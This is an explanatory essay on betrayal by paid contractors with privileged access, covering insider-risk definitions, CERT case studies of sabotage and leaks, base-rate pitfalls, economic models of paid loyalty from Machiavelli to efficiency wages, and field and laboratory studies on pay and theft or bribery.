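# Insider betrayal by paid contractors with access to sensitive systems

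## Who counts as a contractor insider, and what counts as betrayal

Governments and companies give many outsiders access that they could use to do great harm. An army pays local men to hold a road and interpreters to sit in on its briefings. A ministry hires system administrators through a computer services firm, and an AI company gives its unreleased model to hired testers. These people are contractors, who work for pay under a contract but are not employees of the organisation that needs the work. Most do the job and leave, but a few sell, leak or wreck what they can reach, or defect to an opponent.

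Security specialists treat such cases as a form of insider risk, but they have defined "insider" in two ways. *Reducing Insider Risk*, published by CPNI, formerly the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, uses the older definition of someone who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. CPNI's successor, NPSA, dropped that wording in May 2023 and now defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. Paul Martin, in an article for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, accepts both definitions but warns that they mean very different things. A count of insiders under the old definition, which NPSA's case studies of 2009 and 2013 used, includes only wrongdoers, while a count under the new one also includes people who have done nothing wrong.

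"Insider" is now usually used in a broad sense that doesn't imply guilt. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, lists contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff as examples of insiders alongside employees. *Secure your team*, from New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, adds people in an organisation's supply chain. Rex Booth, security chief at the software firm SailPoint, wants the term to cover AI agents and machine accounts as well, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*. But software isn't paid and doesn't sign contracts, so the question of paid loyalty arises only for people and firms.

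| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | A person whom an organisation has given access to its systems, premises or secrets, whether as employee or contractor | A payroll clerk who can open every salary record |
| Contractor | A person or firm that works for a client under a contract, for pay, without being its employee; the firm's own staff count too | A repair firm's technician with a badge for the client's server room |
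| Client | The organisation whose system or secret is at stake and whose money pays for the work | The ministry that owns the server room |
| Auxiliary force | Armed people whom a state pays to fight beside its regular army without belonging to it | A village militia that an army pays by the month |
| Privileged access | Access that lets its holder read, copy or change what ordinary users cannot | An administrator's power to create new accounts |
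| Model weights | The numbers that an AI model learns in training; whoever copies them can run the model without its developer | The files on a cloud provider's machines from which a chatbot runs |
| Red-teamer | A person whom a developer engages to attack or misuse a system, so as to find its weaknesses before release | A chemist who spends two weeks trying to get dangerous recipes out of a new model |
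| Data vendor | A firm that supplies AI developers with training data or human ratings, usually the work of its own contractors | A start-up that pays doctors to grade a model's medical answers |

### Four kinds of betrayal

Betrayal is the deliberate use of granted access against the client. It takes four main forms. Much of the case material on three of them comes from CERT, a Carnegie Mellon University group that collects American insider cases from public records.

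The first is sale, in which a contractor gives an outsider information or access for money. NZSIS gives the example of a person who is paid to let someone else into an organisation's operating system. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders had recruited or induced 14.0 percent of the malicious insiders in the CERT files, and that 21.3 percent had colluded with at least one outsider. For nearly four in five, the files show no outside partner, and so no buyer. Many of those who acted for money committed fraud, using the client's own payment system for profit. Fraud and sale share a motive, but a person who pads insurance claims has not shown a willingness to deal with a foreign service or a rival firm, and figures that combine the two need to be read with that difference in mind.

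Leaking out of grievance or conviction is different because money may play no part. The best-known case is Edward Snowden, a system administrator who worked for the US National Security Agency through the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and said he wanted to expose mass surveillance. *Insider Threats*, from New Jersey's state cybersecurity unit (NJCCIC), calls him "the ultimate insider" because of his post's privileges. Grievances can be much pettier. *Spotlight On* (Weiland, Moore and colleagues, 2010), a CERT study of contractor cases, describes a contract engineer at a manufacturing company who was angry at his supervisor and afraid for his job, and who gave the company's technical drawings to a competitor.

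Sabotage damages the client without necessarily enriching anyone. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), a set of CERT slides, describes a subcontractor at an energy management facility who had a dispute with his employer. The employer barred him from its own premises, but nobody ended his access to the client's. He broke the glass over the emergency power button there and shut down computers that regulated the exchange of electricity between power grids.

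The fourth form, changing sides, occurs mainly in war. A fighter or a whole armed group leaves one party and fights for its opponent. The client loses more than a secret or a machine, because the fighters and their weapons, positions and knowledge of the ground all pass to the enemy. A group can also switch sides openly and to survive, so theories based on a lone dishonest employee fit these cases poorly.

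A single episode may combine several of these. NZSIS notes that an insider may help others commit sabotage by letting them in. Motive and act also vary independently, so a person may leak for money or sabotage out of conviction. Coercion is harder to classify. NZSIS places people who act under threat, for instance to their families, between the unwitting and the deliberate. They knowingly use their access against the client, so they meet the definition of betrayal, but better pay or treatment would not have removed the cause.

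### Infiltrators, careless insiders and hacked contractors

An infiltrator is already working for the opponent when the client hires him. NZSIS calls such people "seeded" and gives the example of a foreign state that places an agent in an organisation, whereas a "self-initiated" insider joins legitimately and misuses the access later. The harm may look the same, but the remedies differ. Checks before hiring might catch an infiltrator, but a person who turns in his third year had nothing to hide when he was hired. A study of why paid people become disloyal should exclude infiltrators, because they were never loyal to the client. Official categories do not always separate the two groups. CPNI's definition included both, and NZSIS's own example of the seeded insider includes someone whom a foreign state "co-opts", which sounds more like recruitment than planting.

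Careless insiders cause harm without meaning to. NZSIS distinguishes the naive, who fall for a trick; those with poor habits, who break rules without knowing it; and the negligent, who break rules knowingly but mean no damage, such as someone who emails sensitive files home to finish a task. Careless and malicious people can appear in the same incident. In a case from the Software Engineering Institute's slides, a law firm sent a technology company's trade secrets to a document-imaging business for copying before a trial. An overworked employee there informally brought in a relative to help, and the relative posted the secrets online. The loss was about $25 million. The relative betrayed the client, but as far as the record shows, the employee only gave the relative access.

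A contractor hacked by outsiders is a victim along with its client, even though the client's data leave through the contractor's systems. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) attributes one recent breach, at the data vendor Mercor, to an attack on third-party software. CISA's category of "third-party threats" includes both contractors who act against the organisation and flaws in systems that expose it to others. A statistic on "third-party incidents" may therefore include very few cases of betrayal.

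### How a contractor differs from an employee

Weiland and colleagues divide contractors' working arrangements into two kinds. In an organisational relationship, the client hands a whole service, such as a helpdesk or claims processing, to another firm, whose staff usually work elsewhere. In an individual relationship, the client takes on a particular person as a consultant, a temporary worker or a "contracted employee", who works full time for the client but is paid through the contracting firm. Of the 11 insiders in outsourced services in the CERT files, 82 percent committed fraud and none committed sabotage. Of the 34 in individual relationships, most of whom held technical posts, 65 percent committed sabotage. Weiland and colleagues suggest that outsourced staff lack the on-site presence and the privileges that sabotage requires.

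Weiland and colleagues found that revenge was the leading motive among individual contractors, often over a job that never came or a contract that the client did not renew. The share is 66 percent in the study's text but 53 percent in its table of motives. In a scenario they present as typical, a company in a hurry took on a contractor as its only system administrator and told him he would become permanent after six months. When he began arriving late and threatened a manager, the company chose someone else and then asked the contractor to train his replacement. That night he used a fake account to plant malicious code, timed to run a week after he left.

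The client pays the firm, which pays the worker, so the client may not know how much the worker receives. In the study's other scenario, a claims processor at an outsourcing firm earned little and struggled with her bills. She noticed that urgent claims needed no second approval and, with her boyfriend, put through more than sixty false ones, which cost the client over $75,000. An employer who set her wage and saw her every day might have noticed trouble. Contractors' ties to the client are also weaker more generally. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) treats insiders' goodwill as essential to keeping deliberate harm rare, and a contractor's goodwill has to extend to at least two organisations.

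Contractors often owe loyalty to several organisations. Nolan reports that Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. These companies compete with one another. Even contractors who serve one client at a time move between clients. INSA (2020), an association of American intelligence contractors and agencies, argues that organisations can manage insiders who often change employers or clients only if they share substantiated information about them. Otherwise, a warning sign recorded by one client does not reach the next.

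Oversight of contractors tends to be split. A procurement office signs the contract and checks delivery, a personnel security office checks people, and the contractor's own managers see the daily conduct that might worry either office. The Software Engineering Institute's slides describe a contracting firm that supplied a government agency with a system administrator. The firm withdrew its offer of a permanent post after he failed a drug test, and dismissed him on a Friday without telling the agency. Over the weekend he attacked the agency's server through an unauthorised account he had created earlier, and the agency's systems were down for 12 hours. Subcontracting divides oversight further. Weiland and colleagues found firms that took on too much work and passed it, with the client's data, to other firms.

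These are all differences of degree, since an employee may be on a six-month contract and a contractor may have worked in the same job for ten years. Employees also betray, and in larger numbers. In the 2019 slides, 73 percent of malicious insiders were not contractors or other business partners, 20 percent were, and the status of the rest was unknown. Weiland and colleagues say that sabotage by contractors follows the same pattern as sabotage by employees.

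### Base rates

Such figures cannot show whether contractors are the safer or the riskier group. Judging that requires comparing contractors' share of known traitors with the base rate, which is their share of all people with access.

Suppose that 1,000 people have access to a client's systems and that ten of them, two contractors and eight employees, have betrayed the client. Contractors make up 20 percent of those ten, but whether that is disproportionate depends on how many of the 1,000 people are contractors.

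| Contractors among the 1,000 | Betrayal rate, contractors | Betrayal rate, employees |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 in 100 (2.0%) | 8 in 900 (0.9%) |
| 200 | 2 in 200 (1.0%) | 8 in 800 (1.0%) |
| 400 | 2 in 400 (0.5%) | 8 in 600 (1.3%) |

Depending on contractors' share of the workforce, the same ten cases could mean that they are more than twice as dangerous as employees, equally dangerous, or less than half as dangerous. The 2010 CERT study had this problem. In an earlier survey, senior executives had named contractors and temporary staff as the greatest internal risk. Weiland and colleagues replied that such people accounted for only 34 of more than 300 cases, roughly 10 percent, with another 11 from outsourced services. They were right that employees were more often the culprits, but they didn't report what share of the workforce were contractors, so the executives may have been right about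 the risk per person. A fair comparison would also count years of access at similar levels of privilege, because someone who stays three months has a quarter of the opportunity of someone who stays a year.

The numbers have a second gap, because known cases are mostly those that someone caught. The Software Engineering Institute warns that its files leave out insiders who escaped detection. Martin goes further and calls the number of known cases a bad metric of risk because it measures the ability to detect. Insiders escape detection partly because colleagues stay silent. For MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, researchers sent employees three increasingly pointed recruiting messages, modelled on real ones from foreign adversaries, and found a reporting rate of no more than 39 percent. Comparisons between employees and contractors would still hold if detection were equally poor for both, but it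 may not be. If the client in the middle row of the table catches half of its disloyal employees but only a quarter of its disloyal contractors, the true totals are 16 employees in 800 and 8 contractors in 200, so the rate is twice as high among contractors instead of equal.

### The kinds of evidence

Every body of evidence has these problems, but the weaknesses differ. Economic theory can show when a paid person gains by defecting, given assumptions about what he wants and knows that may not hold for real people. Experiments can isolate the effect of pay or of a slight, but usually with small sums and no risk of prison. Statistics on civil wars cover many groups, including those that stayed loyal, which almost no other source does. However, they provide little information about individuals and depend on how researchers coded unclear allegiances. Histories of paid forces can trace a change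 in incentives over years, but historians study the forces that revolted more than those that didn't.

Official inquiries can compel documents and witnesses, but they generally begin after a disaster, under a government with a stake in the findings. Espionage files describe motives in detail, though much of that detail comes from spies explaining themselves after arrest. Vetting records show who was rejected, but not what those people would have done. Criminal cases establish facts to a high standard, but only the facts a prosecutor needed, and many matters never reach court because clients prefer to keep them quiet. The incidents at AI companies are the most recent and the fewest, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies themselves.

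## The economic theory of paid loyalty

The classic argument against relying on paid outsiders comes from Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince*, written around 1513. Machiavelli had been an official of the Florentine republic when foreign armies were overrunning Italy and the Italian states hired mercenary captains, or condottieri, to fight for them. He argued in chapter 12 that mercenaries have no reason to keep fighting beyond "a trifle of stipend", which isn't enough to make them willing to die for an employer, so they serve gladly in peacetime and run when war comes.

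Machiavelli thought hiring better captains would not help, because a bad captain loses the war and a good one pursues his own greatness, if necessary at his employer's expense. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448, then allied with them against Milan. Carmagnola won battles for Venice but then seemed lukewarm about the war. The Venetians no longer expected victories from him and didn't dare let him go, so they killed him.

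Some of Machiavelli's complaints about mercenaries concern laziness rather than treachery. He accused the condottieri of avoiding winter campaigns and night attacks, and of freeing prisoners without ransom, to spare themselves effort and danger. In chapter 13 of *The Prince*, he argued that "auxiliaries", troops borrowed from another ruler, are more dangerous than mercenaries because they arrive united and already obey someone else, whereas a hired captain needs time to gain enough authority over his men to harm his employer.

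The weak point in Machiavelli's theory is his treatment of captains who stayed loyal, because his reasoning would let no loyal mercenary count as evidence against it. John Hawkwood, an Englishman who commanded troops for Florence, never turned on the city. Machiavelli wrote that because Hawkwood had never won a conquest, "his fidelity cannot be proved". He attributed the other captains' loyalty to opposition from rivals or to ambitions elsewhere.

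Historians have since challenged the verdict too. In *Mercenaries and their Masters*, Michael Mallett blames foreign rule on Italy's political division, not on the mercenaries, according to a review published by De Re Militari, a society for medieval military history. Another reviewer for the society found Mallett's case generally well made but thought he sometimes went too far, as when he called all armies of the period mercenary in the widest sense. In *The Florentine Army in the Age of the Companies of Adventure* (2018), William Caferro describes the scholarly consensus as a story of decline, from native forces to hired bands and then to captains who grew too powerful. His own work in the Florentine archives, *Toward an Understanding of Florentine Infantry* (2022), suggests that city officials carefully chose skilled professionals. Even Machiavelli, in his dialogue *The Art of War*, presented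 his military ideas through Fabrizio Colonna, a mercenary captain from a family of mercenary captains, according to the article *Machiavelli's Art of War*.

Some hired captains sold out and others served faithfully. Economists have tried to explain the difference by what each man stood to gain and lose.

### Pay as something to lose

Economists call the person who wants work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. The principal can't see everything the agent does, and their interests differ. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) applied this to police officers and other enforcers who could take bribes. They proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if dismissed.

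In *Corruption Lecture*, slides for an MIT course, Ben Olken calculates the wage premium at which an officer expects to gain nothing from corruption. An honest officer earns his wage. A corrupt one earns his wage plus the bribe, B, unless his superiors catch him, which happens with probability p and leaves him with only the wage of his next-best job. The two choices have the same expected payoff when the premium, the gap between the two wages, equals B(1 − p)/p. For a $10,000 bribe and a one-in-four chance of detection, that premium is $30,000.

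This assumes that a caught officer loses the bribe. A contractor who sells a secret may already have spent the money or hidden it abroad. If he keeps the bribe, the required premium rises by exactly that amount, to B/p, or $40,000 in the same example. Even if he is sure to be caught, he must stand to lose more than he was paid to be deterred from selling.

Wage premiums are expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job. A new officer would pay an entrance fee equal to the premium, so he would earn only the market wage overall but still have a lot to lose if fired. If the stakes were high enough, the state could save money by auditing very rarely. Olken objects that high entrance fees would encourage the state to fire people without cause.

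Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, extended the idea to the whole labour market. If a dismissed worker could find an equally good job the next day, dismissal would be no punishment and everyone would shirk. Each firm therefore tries to pay above the going rate, which economists call an efficiency wage. When all firms do this, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly. The lowest wage that prevents shirking in their model is:

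benefit + effort + effort × (rehiring rate + separation rate + interest rate) ÷ detection rate

"Benefit" is what an unemployed person receives, "effort" is the cost to the worker of doing the job properly, and the separation rate is how often jobs end for reasons unrelated to conduct. Suppose a worker's effort costs him $10,000 a year, the separation rate is 0.2, the interest rate is 0.05 and the detection rate is 0.5. If unemployment lasts a year on average, the rehiring rate is 1 and the last term is $25,000. If people with his skills find work in three months, the rehiring rate is 4 and the last term is $85,000.

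A system administrator in high demand on a six-month contract will leave soon and can quickly find other work, so the fear of losing ordinary pay does little to deter him from cheating. Shapiro and Stiglitz write that a worker who will have to leave anyway "might as well cheat on the firm". Dismissal carries no stigma in their model because all workers are identical. In reality, the fear of a bad reputation can also deter cheating, but only if the next client would hear about it.

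### When betrayal pays

Shirking brings a small gain every day, while betrayal may bring one large payment. A simple condition for the second case needs five quantities:

- B, the price a buyer offers, which the betrayer keeps even if the client catches him
- p, the chance that the client catches him
- F, the penalty if it does, with prison and disgrace converted into money
- m, the moral and social cost he bears either way, such as guilt or the loss of friends
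- R, the present value of his future pay above what his next-best job would bring

R is the value today of the contractor's future premiums. Let w be the yearly premium and d the factor that discounts it for each year's delay and risk of non-renewal. If a contractor values a dollar next year at 95 cents and has a 95 percent chance of renewal, d is about 0.9. Next year's premium is worth wd to him today, the following year's is worth wd², and so on, so the sum is R = wd/(1 − d).

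If he stays loyal, he keeps R. If he betrays the client, he gets B and pays m for certain; he keeps R with probability 1 − p, and pays F with probability p. Betrayal is therefore the better bargain when

B + (1 − p)R − pF − m > R, which simplifies to B > p(F + R) + m.

The right-hand side is the threshold, the lowest price worth accepting. The following figures are hypothetical and all assume p = 0.4 and m = 0.

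| Situation | Yearly premium still to come | R | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract expected to continue | $20,000 | $180,000 | $300,000 | $192,000 |
| Intermediary keeps three quarters of the premium | $5,000 | $45,000 | $300,000 | $138,000 |
| Contract about to end | None | $0 | $300,000 | $120,000 |
| Client collapsing | None | $0 | $50,000 | $20,000 |

In the first row, the premium accounts for $72,000 of the threshold and the penalty for $120,000. High pay by itself therefore protects only secrets of modest value. To deter a sale at $1 million with the same penalty and chance of detection, the client would have to pay a premium of about $244,000 every year. On these terms, even someone as well paid as Peter Williams, who sold hacking tools belonging to the defence contractor he worked for, could find a sale worthwhile.

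Raising the penalty F seems to cost the client little if the client rarely has to impose it. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) showed that in the simplest model a firm would spend nothing on monitoring and make each worker post a large bond, to be forfeited if caught. American firms did not demand such bonds, and they did spend money on monitoring. About 7 percent of private non-farm workers were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and businesses spent around $12 billion a year on security.

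Dickens and colleagues thought the most likely reasons firms pay for monitoring instead of relying on harsh penalties were legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishment does to morale. Requiring workers to post a bond, which they forfeit for misconduct, also gives the employer a motive to accuse honest workers. Sending forfeited bonds to charity wouldn't remove that motive, because the employer could still threaten forfeiture to extract harder work or lower pay. States, unlike private clients, can imprison people who betray them, but must convict them first.

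### The last period and the weakening client

The threshold declines as the end of a contract approaches. In the same example, a contractor with five more years of premium has a threshold of about $149,500. With one more year it is $127,200, and in the final year it is $120,000. Economists call this the last-period problem. The timing of the decline depends on when the contractor learns that there will be no more work, which may be well before the last day.

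The problem can also spread to earlier years. The prospect of next year's premium keeps a contractor honest this year, but a premium paid in the final year deters nothing, so the client would save money by withholding it. A contractor who foresees this will ignore the promise of that premium a year earlier, and the same reasoning then applies to the year before that. Courts usually will not enforce a promise of renewal, and MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) make the general point that unenforceable promises hold only while both sides want to keep them.

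Clients can hold back part of the pay until the contractor has left with a clean record. Withholding $180,000, which he would forfeit if caught, would restore the original threshold. But as Shapiro and Stiglitz saw, the client gains by dismissing him just before the payment is due, a problem that bonds share. A client with a good reputation may be able to make the arrangement work, but one that expects to hire only once has less reputation to protect.

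The price of betrayal falls much further when the client is weakening. In the final row of the table, the contractor expects no future pay and doubts that the client's courts will survive to punish him, so the price drops by almost nine tenths. The drop is even greater for a fighter who switches sides openly. He gives up his future pay whether or not anyone catches him, so his threshold is R + pF + m, which comes to $300,000 in normal times and $20,000 during a collapse.

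Betrayal by some insiders can make betrayal safer for others. Olken sets out a version of the bribery model in which the chance of detection equals the share of officials who are still honest. If the wage premium is as large as the bribe, each official expects to earn more by staying honest until half are corrupt, and more by taking bribes after that. A temporary shock could therefore move a workforce from general loyalty to general betrayal, and restoring the old wages might not reverse the change.

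### Chains of subcontractors

When a client pays a firm that pays the worker, rather than paying the worker directly, there are two principal-agent problems, one between client and firm and another between firm and worker. *The Golden Age of Mercenaries*, an economic study of Italian mercenary companies, describes how a Renaissance city signed a short contract with a captain, who then recruited most of the soldiers he needed. The city could bargain with the captain, but what the soldiers could lose by being disloyal depended on him.

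If the intermediary keeps three quarters of a $20,000 premium, the client still pays for $72,000 of deterrence but gets only $18,000 of it. Two intermediaries that each keep half of what reaches them have the same effect.

The intermediary's managers may also keep quiet about a worker's conduct for fear of losing the contract, which makes detection less likely. If their silence cuts the chance of detection from 0.4 to 0.3, the threshold drops from $138,000 to $103,500. Making the intermediary liable for its workers' conduct would give it a reason to look harder for misconduct, but also more reason to hide what it finds.

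### Whether pay and surveillance crowd out loyalty

The discussion so far has treated m as fixed, but how a client pays and monitors people may change it. In *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, Bruno Frey (1993) argued that people who feel a personal bond with an employer take closer monitoring as a sign of distrust and work less hard. Economists call this crowding out. Gaechter, Kessler and Koenigstein (2008) describe a similar risk with pay, where explicit incentives may turn a relationship based on goodwill into one in which the worker calculates costs and benefits. A client that tries to buy loyalty could therefore destroy the loyalty that people would have given without being paid for it.

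Frey expected the crowding-out effect of surveillance to outweigh its disciplining effect where relations are personal, and the reverse where they are abstract, as in a competitive market. Many contractors work for a client they have never met, so surveillance has little goodwill to damage. The risk of damage is greater with contractors who work among the client's staff for years, and these were the contractors who committed the sabotage that Weiland and colleagues counted.

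Goodwill matters most to clients who can no longer pay contractors or punish them. In the ordinary case, raising the chance of detection from 0.4 to 0.5 adds $48,000 to the threshold for betrayal, so monitoring backfires only if it reduces goodwill, m, by more than that. When the client is collapsing, the same increase adds just $5,000, and even slight resentment could outweigh it.

Higher pay doesn't necessarily erode goodwill either. *Fairness and motivation*, from IZA World of Labor, describes how workers may respond to kind and fair treatment with greater effort, and how they judge the intention behind an act as well as its result. A premium might therefore raise both R and m if it looks like a gift, but only R if it looks like hush money. Laboratory tests of wages and bribes provide evidence on the size of such effects. But Frey's argument is about effort, and a person who works less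 hard for an employer that distrusts them may still be far from willing to sell its secrets.

### What the model leaves out

Many betrayals involve no buyer. A leaker with strong convictions may feel that silence is immoral, and a contractor who wants revenge may enjoy the damage. The term m is negative for both. If revenge is worth $200,000 to someone whose threshold would otherwise be $192,000, he will betray his employer without being paid. Raising his pay might help a little, but removing the grievance could help far more.

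Coercion lowers the value of staying loyal. When a contractor's family is under threat, that value falls from R to R minus the harm he expects if he refuses. Neither a wage premium nor a prison sentence is likely to match that harm.

Self-deception is harder to represent because the condition takes beliefs about p and m as given. People may persuade themselves that nobody will catch them, that the file was harmless, or that the client owed them the money. The wish to betray then partly shapes those beliefs.

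The theory is testable only where something observable changes, such as pay, time remaining, the client's strength or the price offered. An economist could fit all these cases into the formula by choosing a suitable m, but that would repeat Machiavelli's mistake with Hawkwood, because a moral cost nobody can measure can be used to explain any outcome after the fact.

### Four predictions

Betrayal should rise when pay stops. The effect of late pay is less clear, because wages owed work like a bond. A soldier owed six months' pay loses it if he deserts, so betrayal should rise when people stop believing that the money will arrive. Unpaid people are also angry, however, so either resentment or financial calculation could explain a wave of betrayals after a missed payday.

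The risk of betrayal should also rise near the end of a contract, once the contractor knows it will not be renewed. A useful test would compare contractors whose contracts simply expire with those the client has rejected. If only the rejected contractors betray the client, grievance is a better explanation than the loss of future work.

Under the theory, betrayal should rise when the client weakens, even among people still receiving full pay, because they discount future wages and punishments that may never come. If paid forces mostly stayed loyal to clients that were visibly losing, that would count heavily against the theory.

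Finally, betrayal should become more common when buyers offer more money. A higher offer doesn't insult the contractor, shorten the contract or weaken the client, so it separates greed from grievance better than the other three changes do. It is also the hardest of the four to observe, because outsiders seldom learn of refused offers.

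## Experiments and field studies on pay, grievance and dishonesty

Researchers have tested parts of this theory by changing people's pay or supervision, or by finding employers that did so, and then measuring dishonesty. The dishonesty was mostly petty, such as missing stock in a factory, missing cash in a shop till or a one-dollar bribe at a roadblock. The studies are useful because some can show whether people acted from resentment or calculation, which is rarely possible in cases of real betrayal.

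### Pay cuts and how employers explain them

The best-known field study, *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990), tested whether a good explanation for a pay cut would reduce theft. An American manufacturer of small mechanical parts had lost two large contracts and, to avoid layoffs, cut wages by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one of them, chosen at random, the company president spent about 90 minutes with the workers. He apologised, showed them charts of the company's cash flow and took questions for an hour. At the other, a vice president spent about 15 minutes with the workers, expressed no regret and said he had a plane to catch. A third plant, which did not depend on the lost contracts, kept its normal pay.

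Each week, staff from headquarters who did not know the hypothesis counted the stock and worked out what percentage was missing without a legitimate reason. The three plants had similar rates before and after the pay cut. During the cut, the average rate was 8.9 percent at the plant with the poor explanation, 5.7 percent at the plant with the good one and 3.7 percent at the plant with no cut. Twelve of the 52 workers at the plant with the poor explanation resigned, compared with one at the other two plants combined.

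Resentment explains the gap of 3.2 points between the first two plants better than fear of losing a good job does, because a ten-week cut hardly changes what a job is worth over several years. The size of the cut can't explain the gap, since workers at both plants lost the same share of their pay. But resentment may not be the only cause of the theft. Workers who received the good explanation did not report feeling less fairly paid, yet theft at their plant was still two points higher than where pay had not changed, perhaps because some needed the money.

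The study's main weakness is that it covered only three plants. Greenberg had complete questionnaires from 143 workers, but the theft figures were for whole plants, so a local difference in attitudes to stealing could have produced the result. He could not rule out seasonal swings in theft, or tell whether the apology, the charts or the president's rank had produced the effect. He also could not tell whether workers stole things because they wanted them or because they wished to hurt the company.

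Other research suggests that treatment matters, not just pay. *Correlates of Employee Theft* describes a survey at 18 fast-food restaurants where theft was a problem. Employees' views on whether procedures were fair helped explain how much theft they had observed, but their job satisfaction and views on whether pay was fair did not. The causation could run the other way, since people who see a lot of stealing may conclude that the restaurant is badly run.

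A client may find it hard to give contractors the kind of explanation that worked in Greenberg's study, because it often deals only with the contracting firm. The workers then hear about a pay cut from someone who didn't make the decision and may not know the reasons for it.

### Higher pay in a bribery game

Laboratory experiments can vary pay while holding everything else constant. In *The Influence of Wages on Public Officials' Corruptibility*, Van Veldhuizen (2012) paired participants in Amsterdam, with one acting as a citizen and the other as a public official, although the instructions didn't use those words. In each of 25 rounds, the citizen could offer the official a bribe. The official accepted or refused it and then chose between a neutral option and a corrupt one, which benefited the citizen but took 30 cents from a charity. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance of disqualification,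 in which case both players would lose everything they had earned in the game. Some officials received the same income as the citizen and others received more.

The main sessions had 76 participants, and 84 more played a version with no risk of detection. The table gives the average share of bribes that officials accepted in rounds 11 to 25, once they had learned the game.

| | Low-paid officials | High-paid officials |
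|---|---|---|
| 0.3 percent chance of detection | 91% | 38% |
| No chance of detection | 97% | 79% |

Higher pay greatly reduced bribe-taking, but mainly when there was some risk of being caught. Fear of losing money can't explain this, because the expected loss from accepting a bribe was about 3 points for a low-paid official and 4 for a high-paid one, while the average offer was around 10. High-paid officials were therefore refusing bribes that were financially worth taking. In a questionnaire afterwards, they gave the charity more weight than low-paid officials did, but only in the sessions with monitoring. Van Veldhuizen suggests that even a tiny chance of detection may signal that taking bribes is wrong.

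If so, good pay and light monitoring can together make betrayal feel more wrong. Frey's warning about surveillance may not apply to these players, who had no personal bond with an employer.

The figures of 91 and 38 percent come from only 27 pairs, mostly students, and participants in the main sessions earned less than €18 on average. Higher pay had a weaker effect on the choice that harmed the charity. It reduced corrupt choices by 27 percentage points in the later rounds, which was significant only at the 10 percent level, and by 15 points over the whole game, which was not statistically significant.

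Earlier laboratory studies had found mixed results, including one in which better-paid officials were more corrupt. Van Veldhuizen thinks the results may differ because of whose income officials compared with their own. In his game, they could compare it with that of the person offering the bribe, whereas an earlier experiment that found no effect had varied their pay relative to an uninvolved third party. If so, even a generous raise may do little to deter contractors who deal with rich buyers, because they would still be much poorer than the buyers.

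### Higher pay in shops and at roadblocks

Evidence from ordinary workplaces also favours higher pay, though less dramatically. In *Can Wages Buy Honesty?*, Chen and Sandino (2012) found that convenience stores with higher pay relative to competing stores lost less cash and stock, after adjusting for the staff, the monitoring and the local economy. Their employees were also less likely to collude in stealing stock. The data came mainly from 2004 and 2005 and covered about 250 stores in 31 chains, according to the business magazine strategy+business.

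The reduction in theft did not cover the cost of the higher wages. In an example reported by The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises academic research, a raise of $1 an hour would cost $16,285 a year and prevent $6,362 of theft, which is 39 percent of the cost. The employer would have to recover the rest through lower turnover or harder work by employees.

Chen and Sandino did not change anyone's wages, so they could not show that pay itself made people honest. Better-paying stores may attract more honest applicants, as Chen acknowledged in the University of Illinois' *Higher retail wages correlate with lower levels of employee theft*. She also pointed out that missing stock includes goods that customers shoplifted. Whether high pay attracts honest people or keeps them honest may not matter to an employer, but it matters more to a client considering a raise for contractors it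 already has, because a raise can't change whom it hired.

In July 2010, Ghana's government doubled police salaries, partly to reduce bribery on the roads. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang studied the effect in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, using records that truck drivers kept between Ghana's port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Drivers wrote down how long each stop lasted, what they paid and what kind of official had stopped them. The sample included 2,147 truck trips and more than 47,000 stops from 2006 to 2012. The study compared the police with two groups whose pay had not doubled, Ghana's customs officers and officials in Burkina Faso.

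Relative to customs officers, the police spent 19 percent longer pressing for each bribe after the raise and took about 25 percent more money per stop. The difference was only about 25 cents, but it was the opposite of what the government intended. The police let 19 percent of trucks go without paying, up from 10 percent, but they also stopped trucks more often, so the number of bribes per trip did not fall.

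The estimates cover only trucks with their papers in order, about a third of long-haul traffic. Police and customs bribes were already following different trends before the reform, so Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang advise caution about the size of the increase. Customs officers also began taking smaller bribes after July 2010, which may account for part of the gap. But the result held up when the researchers compared Ghana with Burkina Faso, and the estimates would have to be far off for the raise to have reduced bribery.

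The theory can explain why the raise might have failed, since the government did not increase enforcement along with pay and officers may have seen little risk of dismissal. But it doesn't explain why bribes grew. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang credit the idea behind their explanation to Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra. He told them the raise had made policemen more important people, who then felt they needed the income that important people have.

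Higher pay can raise expectations as well as loyalty. Comparisons between countries don't show which effect is more common. *Money matters*, a study of public-sector wages and corruption, calls the empirical link "surprisingly weak".

### What people expect to earn later

In the theory, pay deters betrayal because people want to keep receiving it. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2013), in *Corruption Dynamics*, tested whether dishonest income has the same effect. They studied an Indian scheme that guarantees paid work on public projects, where officials could steal by reporting more days of work than people had done. They estimated the theft by comparing official records with their own household survey.

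On 1 May 2007, the daily wage under the scheme rose, so each invented day of work became more valuable to a dishonest official. This gave officials a reason to steal more right away, but it also made future theft more valuable, which gave them a reason to steal cautiously and keep their posts. Niehaus and Sukhtankar call this second incentive the "golden goose" effect, after the fable in which a greedy owner kills the goose that lays golden eggs.

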